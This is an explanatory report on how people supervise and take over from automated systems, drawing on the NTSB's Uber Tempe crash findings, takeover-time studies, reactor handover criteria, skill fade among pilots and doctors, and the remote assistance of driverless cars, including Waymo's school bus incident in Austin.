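### The crash in Tempe

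On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the system and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the collision from the car's data and cameras. The sequence below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

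| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Reaches 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
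| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

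The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. Whenever it reclassified her, it did not use her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. Uber relied on the operator to deal with such emergencies, but the system gave no alert when the delay began.

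The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. It concluded that the crash probably happened because the operator was not monitoring the road and the driving system, and called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

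She had good reason to expect an uneventful trip. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Watching television clearly broke the rules, but it was predictable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it checked videos infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a possible breach.

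Several of Uber's decisions had left this one person as the only safeguard when the software failed:

- Uber used to put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet to make recording easier. This allowed it to run more cars.
- It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its driving system was on. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.
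- It had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely reviewed the footage. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash.
- It had no safety division and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risks of testing on public roads.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own safety systems switched on. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the driver had done nothing, automatic braking would have avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably gives a favourable estimate.

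The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and lacking measures against their complacency. It also found that the pedestrian contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona contributed by not overseeing testing sufficiently.

### Cameras, tasks and displays

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes in real time would probably have detected the Tempe operator's glances long before the crash. After the crash, Uber began monitoring operators' attention in real time and put a second person back in the car. The NTSB said these changes only began to address the weaknesses in oversight.

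A camera that checks where drivers are looking may prevent the long glances away seen in Tempe, but it cannot detect or correct a mistaken belief about what the car will do. In a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues, 76 people supervised highly reliable automated cars on a test track, while reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The drivers then met an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag, that the automation would not avoid. Twenty-one of them, or 28%, crashed into it while looking at it, although some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Many had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

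Regular tasks can also make operators look attentive when they aren't. Uber told its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but someone can do that while thinking about something else. Bainbridge similarly noted that operators can fill in a log without noticing the numbers.

A task is more useful if people have to follow the process to do it. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, some participants took over an automated monitoring task by hand for ten minutes mid-session. They later caught more of the automation's failures than those who had not. Because the experiment measured detection, it is better evidence of monitoring than a hand on the wheel, though a laboratory session cannot show how long the benefit would last in a real job.

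Better displays could improve situation awareness if they show what the automation is doing and why. But a display also competes for attention. *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) describes how automation often introduced the distractions that pilots had to manage. The NTSB found that Uber's tablet simplified the operator's work, but that removing the second person increased the demands on the one who remained. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that clearer displays reduced the effects of automation failure, though they had too few experiments to rule out a benefit.

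An alert can reach an operator who is not looking at a display. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, Uber's system sounded a warning that it was about to disengage, and the operator took control three seconds later. So she could respond to a warning, at least in an undemanding situation, but the warning of the crash itself came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber's system could not have warned her much earlier, because it did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. The Volvo's own warning could have sounded more than a second before that, because it detected hazards with a separate system.

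## Taking back control and keeping the skill to do it

The Uber operator responded to that earlier warning with a takeover, in which control passes from machine to person while the process is running. A takeover has several steps, and a person can fail at any of them.

Suppose a driver is reading messages while her car drives itself along a motorway, and roadworks close the lane ahead. She has to notice that she needs to take over, either from a chime or by watching the road. She then has to understand the situation, including the speed of the traffic and whether there is a lorry beside her. She has to decide whether to brake or change lanes, and then do it. Finally, she has to confirm that she has control, because the car will drift if she wrongly thinks it is still steering.

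When drivers take back control from an automated vehicle, getting their hands to the wheel is the easy part. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It cites evidence that drivers get physically ready in about the same time whatever the situation, perhaps because the movement is mostly a reflex. The time until a driver's first deliberate input varies far more. A sensor that detects two hands on the wheel therefore doesn't show whether the driver has noticed a hazard.

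Sometimes the machine has not asked for help, and the person has to decide whether to step in at all. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, treat this as a comparison of costs. Let A be the expected future cost if the machine keeps control and H the cost if the person takes it. Let c be the cost of switching, such as effort or added risk, and p the probability that the person really does intervene when the plan calls for it. Leaving the machine alone costs A. Planning to override it costs c + pH + (1 − p)A. The override is cheaper when

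A − H > c / p

If switching carries a penalty of 2 units and the person intervenes half the time, human control has to be better than machine control by more than 4 units to justify the switch, or by more than 20 if the person intervenes one time in ten. Relying on an inattentive supervisor is therefore worthwhile only when the machine is doing very badly. Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on keeping a drone at a set height, and they leave measuring how often real operators intervene (p) to later work.

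### Handover as the test for reactors

In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) make a high level of automation conditional on whether control can pass between person and machine, in either direction, with acceptable risk. Small modular reactors are compact plants that rely heavily on passive safety measures, which need neither electrical power nor an operator. Mascherona and colleagues expect AI to control more of these plants over time, with a person sharing control or supervising.

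They list seven generic control actions and a larger number of ways these can go wrong. The table gives one unsafe scenario for each action. A "trigger" is a sign that control should pass, such as a safety margin that the plant has exceeded or a fault in the automation.

| Control action | An unsafe scenario |
|---|---|
| The person watches for triggers | The person goes on watching after a trigger has appeared, instead of taking over |
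| The machine watches for triggers and checks itself for faults | The machine stops checking before the takeover is complete |
| The machine asks the person to take over | The request comes when the process is already in a critical phase |
| The person asks for control back | The person asks during a phase that the machine should control |
| The person takes over from the machine | The person does not know the current state of the process |
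| The person passes control to the machine | The person does so although triggers are showing |
| The machine takes over from the person | The machine acts too late after the person has become incapacitated |

The last two actions are easy to forget in a discussion of human fallback. The machine is the fallback when an operator collapses or keeps control of a process that only the machine can control safely.

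In British law, a risk is "acceptable" only if a plant's owner has reduced it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it gained, and the remaining risk is tolerable in itself. For takeovers, Mascherona and colleagues want designers to find and deal with the causes of failure, follow established good practice, add margins and backups for causes they have missed, and, if necessary, calculate how likely a failure is.

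The paper does not calculate this for any scenario, and nobody has yet tried its test on a real plant. It calls the handover "highly risky" but cites an article about AI systems seizing power from humanity, which is a different kind of takeover. Because the paper rules out full autonomy from the start, it cannot show whether a reactor would be safer with no handover.

The paper mentions an incident that is better evidence. On 25 April 2010, Unit 1 of Arkansas Nuclear One was at about 20% power after refuelling. The instruments that measure reactor power read about 30%, and technicians were about to recalibrate them. An automatic system moved the control rods in response to those readings, so the procedure required an operator to put rod control in manual first. According to a draft notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2010), a technician said the team was ready to go to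 manual. The operator replied that the system was in manual, but it was still in automatic.

When the technicians adjusted the instruments, the rods withdrew for about 38 seconds. Power rose to an indicated 49.55% before an automatic trip shut the reactor down. The operators did not have time to finish working out why the rods were moving.

This takeover failed when two people agreed about the position of a switch and neither checked it. It needed no fast reactions or unusual skill. The NRC blames the miscommunication, weak supervision, the lack of a briefing beforehand and staff's failure to follow a procedure. An interlock that prevented calibration while the rods were under automatic control might have caught the mistake despite the miscommunication.

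### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to take over, or from the event that should prompt a response, until the driver intervenes. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. These yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group and experimental condition. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

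Comparisons within the same experiment show what makes drivers faster or slower.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

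*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time to do it, so an average takeover time partly reflects how much they hurry. The effect of having taken over before matters for cars that rarely need help, because a study participant may take over several times in an afternoon, while the owner of a very reliable car may do so once a year and be out of practice every time.

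Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that their meta-analysis used averages, whereas collisions come from the few drivers who take much longer. They also point out that it measured how quickly people took over, not how well. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars. Liang and colleagues calculate a much shorter average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, though test drivers may be more prepared for trouble than car owners.

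Danger can also keep growing after the driver has taken over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. The cars had partial (Level 2) automation, and the drivers often took over without any request. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. The time to collision is how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the low point came on average 1.2 seconds after switch-off.

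A measurement that stops when the driver first touches the brake would miss some of the worst moments, so Wang and Zhou want engineers to keep assessing collision risk after the automation disengages. The 78.5% does not prove that the takeovers made driving more dangerous, because a gap keeps closing until someone brakes hard enough, and there is no matching figure for people who drove by hand throughout.

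### How much warning drivers get

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Experiments often use seven seconds, but one of the studies that popularised this figure found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend 5 to 15 seconds. On average, those recommendations leave about 6 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so that the driver has time to carry out a manoeuvre as well as begin it.

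A request to take over can come too early, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the individual driver needs, using signs such as gaze and hand position, and then add a margin. This could help a driver who is holding a phone, but the prediction could itself fail.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a minimum time for drivers to take back control from systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it must issue a "transition demand" and cut off whatever the driver is watching on the car's own screens. If the driver does not respond, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop. The car may not begin this manoeuvre until ten seconds after the demand, unless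 the system or the car has a severe failure.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average in the meta-analysis and is in the middle of the range researchers recommend. The car also has to keep driving safely during those seconds, so it stays under control even if the driver is slow to take over. Drivers of partially automated cars get no such period, and under a separate United Nations regulation on driver assistance they remain responsible throughout.

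*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved rules for fully automated vehicles. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object by the end of January 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

### A tenfold improvement that shrinks

When a car needs its driver to take over less often, the driver has fewer chances to fail but may be more likely to fail each time. A calculation using only illustrative numbers shows how much this could reduce the benefit of fewer takeovers.

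Suppose the driver has 8 seconds to take over. Takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, in which most people are fairly quick and a few are very slow. Its spread, sigma, is 0.6. If m is the median takeover time and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of takeovers that come too late is

1 − Φ( ln(8/m) / 0.6 )

With a median of 2.7 seconds, ln(8/2.7) is 1.086. Dividing by 0.6 gives 1.81, and about 3.5% of a normal distribution lies above that. At first, the automation alerts the driver to take over once every 1,000 hours. Engineers then improve it so that it does this once every 10,000 hours. But the driver is now less practised and more absorbed in other things, and has a median of 5 seconds.

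| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per 100,000 hours | 100 | 10 |
| Median takeover time | 2.7 s | 5 s |
| Takeovers that fail | 3.5% | 22% |
| Failed takeovers per 100,000 hours | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The gain has shrunk from tenfold to 1.6-fold. If the median were about 6.4 seconds, 35% of takeovers would fail and there would be no gain.

The median takeover time could plausibly rise to 5 seconds for some drivers, but that figure is probably too pessimistic for others. In the meta-analysis, holding a device added 1.33 seconds, and a first takeover took 1.00 second longer than a second one. Adding both to the average of 2.7 seconds gives about 5 seconds. But nobody has shown that the two effects can be added together, and the average already included some drivers who were holding devices or taking over for the first time.

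The result also depends on the spread. The averages and standard deviations that Liang and colleagues list for single experimental conditions imply a sigma between about 0.25 and 0.55. Drivers on the road differ more than volunteers in one experiment, which is a reason to choose 0.6. But with a sigma of 0.4, the improved automation would be worse than the original, with 1.2 failures per 100,000 hours instead of 0.33. Almost everyone would have beaten the 8-second limit before the improvement, and many of them would miss it once the median was slower.

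A longer warning would restore the whole gain. A driver with a median of 5 seconds would need 14.8 seconds of warning to do as well as the original driver did with 8. At 100 km/h, the car would have to detect the problem about 410 metres ahead instead of 220. An engineer who makes the automation more reliable may therefore also need to make it detect problems from further away.

### What an operator's response is worth

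Chemical plants and refineries rely on people more cautiously. In layer of protection analysis, engineers list the safeguards that stand between a fault and an accident and assign each a probability of failing when it is needed. They usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm will fail one time in ten, which is also HSE's typical figure. If a fault would otherwise cause an accident once in ten years, the alarm and the operator together reduce that to once in a hundred years.

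The operator gets this credit only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure started the trouble. If a sensor sticks at a low reading and the vessel overfills, an alarm that uses the same sensor will not alert the operator. The plant also needs the clear alarm and simple written response that HSE recommends, and someone who is always there to hear the alarm and has practised the response. A second operator who relies on the same alarm does not normally earn a second factor of ten.

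Operators also need enough time to work out what is happening, act, and let the action take effect. Analysts commonly look for at least ten minutes when the operator can act from the control room, and longer when somebody has to walk to a valve.

By that standard, a driver with 8 seconds would earn no credit. This is a little unfair to drivers, because braking for an obstacle is far more familiar than diagnosing a chemical process. But fixing the credit and its conditions in advance would be useful on the road too. In the worked example, the driver of the original car fails less than one time in ten, and the driver of the improved car fails more than two times in ten. An analyst who assumed one in ten for both would overestimate the failures of the first car and expect only 1.0 per 100,000 hours from the second, less than half the true number.

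### Which skills fade

Bainbridge argued that operators who rarely take over lose the ability to do it well. Studies of airline pilots suggest that some abilities last much longer than others.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning held up fairly well, even though they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that computers normally handle for them. Without a map display, some lost track of where the aircraft was. Others struggled to work out the next step in navigation or recognise that an instrument had failed.

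In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach in a simulator by hand, without the usual guidance. Short-haul pilots, who land far more often, flew it more accurately than long-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The groups flew different types of aircraft at work, so practice may not explain the whole gap.

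Pilots seem to need regular practice to keep their manual control precise, but they do not lose the skill altogether without it. Losing the ability to diagnose faults may be the greater worry, because even a pilot who often lands by hand can go years without seeing an instrument fail.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that provided direct evidence of what happens when experts lose a machine they have become used to. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

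Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 procedures (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other explanations are more plausible. The doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and there was no comparison group that never used it. Patients in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the season or a wider trend may have affected the results. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors would have recovered.

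A later trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

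| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse without AI at the end than at the beginning.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a modest loss of skill would fit both. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian study estimates that the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI, with a plausible range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate for adenomas is 31% lower, with a range from 11% to 47% lower. AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced group provides weaker evidence about lost skill, because its members were still learning and three of them performed 25 or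 fewer procedures in the last phase.

A person can also fail to acquire a skill that earlier generations had. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026), a paper on AI in education, distinguishes this from losing an existing skill. It cites an experiment in which programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI help later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors than those who learned it without help. An automated plant could face the same problem when the operators who once ran it by hand retire, since their successors would never have learned to do so.

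### Practice in simulators and on the job

Simulators are the obvious way to maintain skills that people seldom use, and the only realistic way to practise for rare and dangerous failures. A crew can safely practise responding to an engine fire ten times in a day, and an instructor can pause the exercise to explain what went wrong.

Simulator training is limited because people usually know what is coming. In 2013, Casner and two colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall, both as they were used to seeing them in training and as a surprise. The pilots responded promptly to the familiar versions, but more slowly and less consistently to the surprises. They had learned what to do once they recognised an emergency, but had much less practice at recognising one.

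Training can present varied emergencies without warning. In a 2018 experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, pilots who had trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios coped better with a surprise than pilots who had trained with predictable ones. The experiment was small, and the pilots faced the surprise soon after training, so the results do not show how often they would need to repeat the training.

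Practising on the real system costs less and happens more often. Since 2013, the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. This should help with the precision that Haslbeck and Hoermann measured. It will help less with diagnosis, because conditions are suitable only when nothing is wrong.

Practice without the machine can also harm the people it protects. In the Norwegian figures, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients when they used AI and 31.9% when they did not. If a hospital made them work without AI to maintain their skills, they might miss polyps in seven or eight more of every hundred patients. Trifonov and Levit propose that, where a person needs to keep a skill, the machine should show its answer only after the person has made an attempt. A doctor could inspect a stretch of bowel alone and then switch on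 the AI for a second look. The procedure would take longer, and nobody in these studies tested whether it preserves skill.

Trifonov and Levit also want to test what people can do after the help is removed. For a plant, this means switching off the automation in the simulator without warning and seeing whether the crew can bring the process under control. Records of hours trained or alarms acknowledged do not measure this ability.

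### Reaching a safe state without a person

All these measures are meant to make people better at taking over, but some designers would prefer not to depend on people to do so. In Tampere University's *Advancing the safety of AI-driven machinery requires closer collaboration with humans* (2024), Marea de Koning, who researches the safety of automated off-road machinery, considers it impractical to rely on human intervention in autonomous machines because people's performance can decline when they work with automation. The machine therefore has to manage its own behaviour safely.

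Suppose that, in the worked example, the car brings itself safely to a stop 99 times out of 100 when the driver fails to respond. The 2.2 failed takeovers per 100,000 hours would then result in 0.022 dangerous events. No plausible training programme would improve drivers a hundredfold. However, this calculation holds only if whatever caused the takeover request does not also prevent the stop. If a failing sensor triggered the request, the car may be unable to detect where to pull over.

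De Koning also says that nobody can anticipate every hazard an AI-controlled machine might meet. This favours a simple automatic stop, because a machine can stop without identifying the exact problem. But it still has to detect that there is a problem, and Uber's software in Tempe did not do so until 1.2 seconds before the impact. A separate device that monitors a few basic limits, such as distance to an obstacle or pressure in a vessel, is less likely to make the same mistake as the main system.

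An automatic safe state works best where the machine can stop quickly and stand still without causing harm. A quarry loader is a good example if people keep clear of it, and so is a pressure vessel with a relief valve. A car is a less certain case because where it stops matters. UN Regulation No. 157 counts both the hard shoulder and the car's current lane as possible stopping places. Stopping in a live lane is better than driving on blind, but the car then obstructs the traffic behind it.

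A reactor can shut down in seconds, as Arkansas Nuclear One did, but its fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling for a long time. The plant therefore has to maintain its safe state. Small modular reactors are designed to do more of this passively, but Mascherona and colleagues point out that passive measures cannot deal with every accident, and handling the rest requires power, people or both.

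An aircraft in flight can't pull over and stop as a car can, but since 2020 some small aircraft have had a system that picks an airport and lands there if the pilot becomes incapacitated. A machine can therefore be the fallback in the air, at least when the aircraft itself is working. The system would help less if the automation had disengaged because its instruments were wrong.

When the autopilot disconnected on Air France flight 447 in June 2009, the crew noticed the warning and took the controls at once, but they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. Ice had blocked its speed sensors over the Atlantic. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then one of the pilots had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The crew had more than four minutes between the disconnection and the impact, far longer than drivers get, but they never recognised the stall, and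 all 228 people on board died.

Where a machine cannot stop, its designer can still avoid handing over everything at once. The automation could hold the aircraft level at a steady engine setting, which does not require a speed reading, and show the crew which instruments disagree. The pilots would still have to find the fault and land, but they would not have to fly by hand while looking for the fault.

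## Helping driverless vehicles from a distance

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so it has to reach a safe state by itself. But a car that has stopped in front of an unexpected row of cones still has a passenger to deliver and traffic behind it. The companies that run these cars therefore employ people who help from an office, which may be on another continent. These people wait for a question from any car in the fleet, whereas the operator in Tempe had the job of watching one car in case it went wrong.

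In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator, asked seven companies how they organise remote help for driverless vehicles. Their replies describe the job in unusual detail but leave out some of the most important numbers.

### Five ways to help a car

Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant person gives to an automated vehicle with no driver. This definition comes from SAE International, an engineering body that also defines the levels of driving automation. The NTSB uses it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Remote assistance is easily confused with four other jobs.

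| Job | What the person does | Who steers and brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Answers the car's question or suggests a path | The car |
| Remote driving | Operates the controls over a data link | The distant person |
| Dispatch | Decides where vehicles go and when | The car, or its driver |
| Crash response | Calls the emergency services, talks to police and passengers, arranges towing | The car, if it can still move |
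| Roadside recovery | Goes to the car and drives or tows it away | The person on the spot |

In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the advice that Aurora's staff give its driverless trucks to the help that dispatchers give human drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison between its agents and aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher follows a flight from beginning to end, while a Waymo agent answers one question and moves on to another car.

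One agent may also do two of these jobs within minutes. On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road between queueing cars near a school. The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and the child reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo agent in Michigan phoned 911 and later, without driving the car, gave it directions to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The call was crash response and the directions were remote assistance.

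### One request, step by step

Suppose temporary barriers block the usual lane at a hotel's pick-up area. The companies' replies to Markey suggest roughly this sequence:

1. The car's software detects a situation that it cannot interpret with confidence. The car stops or slows down.
2. The car sends a request with live images, often including a specific question or a proposed plan. Motional's agents see through the outside cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear the passengers. Zoox's agents also see what the car intends to do.
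3. A computer assigns the request to a free agent. At Waymo, the agent must have passed a test for that type of request.
4. The agent answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another one, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the barriers.
5. The car checks the advice against what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays or rejects it. In an example that Waymo has published, a car put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
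6. If no advice works, the car stays where it is, and the company may send someone to fetch it.

At Waymo the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the agent then becomes available to the rest of the fleet.

Whether the agent is in the loop or on it depends on what the car does before it gets an answer. Waymo's cars keep working on the problem, and Waymo states in its reply that they resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent responds. In those cases the agent is at most on the loop, and a late answer changes nothing. If the car will not move until someone answers, the agent is in the loop for that decision, a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. Receiving a request puts an agent in the loop only if the car needs the answer to continue, although Zoox describes its staff as not "in the loop" until they receive a request.

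Because the car can reject advice, it moves from a stop where it is waiting for help only if the person advises it to and its software accepts the advice. None of the ten levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes a person proposing an action that the computer can reject. At every level where both take part in the decision, the computer proposes and the person approves or objects.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

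*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, combines the seven replies with answers to his staff's follow-up questions. Latency in the table is the time data takes to travel one way between car and agent, excluding the time the agent spends thinking.

| Company | Where agents work | One-way latency | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
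| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | No |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Tesla allows remote driving only as a last resort, to move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to reach it. The car must be stationary when the operator takes control. Waymo has a tool for a similar purpose, which would let a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph by choosing among fixed steering angles. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it replied.

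Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. The agents there hold Philippine driving licences and receive training in American road rules. Markey's office considers both the distance and the foreign licences unnecessary risks. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, had asked the US transport department to investigate.

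The worry about distance seems overstated for remote assistance. Latency at Waymo's foreign and American centres differs by a tenth of a second, and a pedestrian walks about 14 centimetres in that time. While an agent spends five seconds studying the images, the pedestrian walks seven metres. Most of the delay therefore comes from the agent's thinking time, and the car has to check the advice against fresh sensor data wherever the agent sits. In remote driving, by contrast, every steering correction crosses the data link. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and at 10 mph a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time. Latency therefore matters most for Tesla, which did not disclose its figure.

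All seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it would not be very informative anyway, since its cars resolve most requests on their own. Motional gave only proportions. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and better lane-changing software has since cut that share to about 6%.

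Markey's office suspects that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. The figures Waymo has released limit how frequent that help could be. Seventy agents for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars is one for every 43 cars, far too few to be secretly driving them. Those agents provide about 11,800 hours of work a week, during which the cars cover more than 4 million miles. If every agent answered a request every 30 seconds nonstop, there would be one answer for about every three miles. The true rate must be lower, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is one in ten miles or one in a thousand.

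According to the replies, working conditions also differ widely. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo judges its agents on both correctness and handling time, and immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake. An agent gets far more practice than a car owner who takes over once a year. But most of that practice is probably with routine questions, and measuring handling time could encourage agents to rush the unusual ones.

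### Who keeps the driving task

The companies' main defence is that an agent never takes over the driving, or in Tesla's case almost never. Engineers call the second-by-second work of steering, braking and responding to traffic the dynamic driving task. As long as the car performs all of it, a lost connection does not leave the car without a driver, and no agent has to react in time to prevent a collision. The car can also reject advice that would make it hit something. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe even if nobody answers its request, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo adds that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited its programme in 2025 and confirmed that its agents assist the cars and do not drive them.

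This is a good answer to the concern that a slow or careless agent could crash a car, and it removes the time pressure of a takeover. But a car that steers and brakes perfectly can still act on wrong information about whether it is allowed to go.

### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from its side, were extended. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop for such a bus on an undivided road like this one.

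An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus from behind, in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a request to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car overtook it and passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it, and nobody was hurt.

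Five human drivers broke the same law at the same bus, so the Waymo car behaved no worse than the traffic around it. The case is instructive because the car had acted correctly until a person's answer led it to break the law.

Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old images. The agent answered from Michigan, so Waymo's use of agents with foreign licences cannot explain the answer. A delay is also unlikely to explain it, because the stop arms were out the whole time. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

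The office also took the event as evidence against the claim that cars ignore dangerous advice. A car's ability to reject advice protects mainly against advice that contradicts its sensors. For example, a car can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. In this event, the car had asked about the bus's signals because its software could not settle the matter, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

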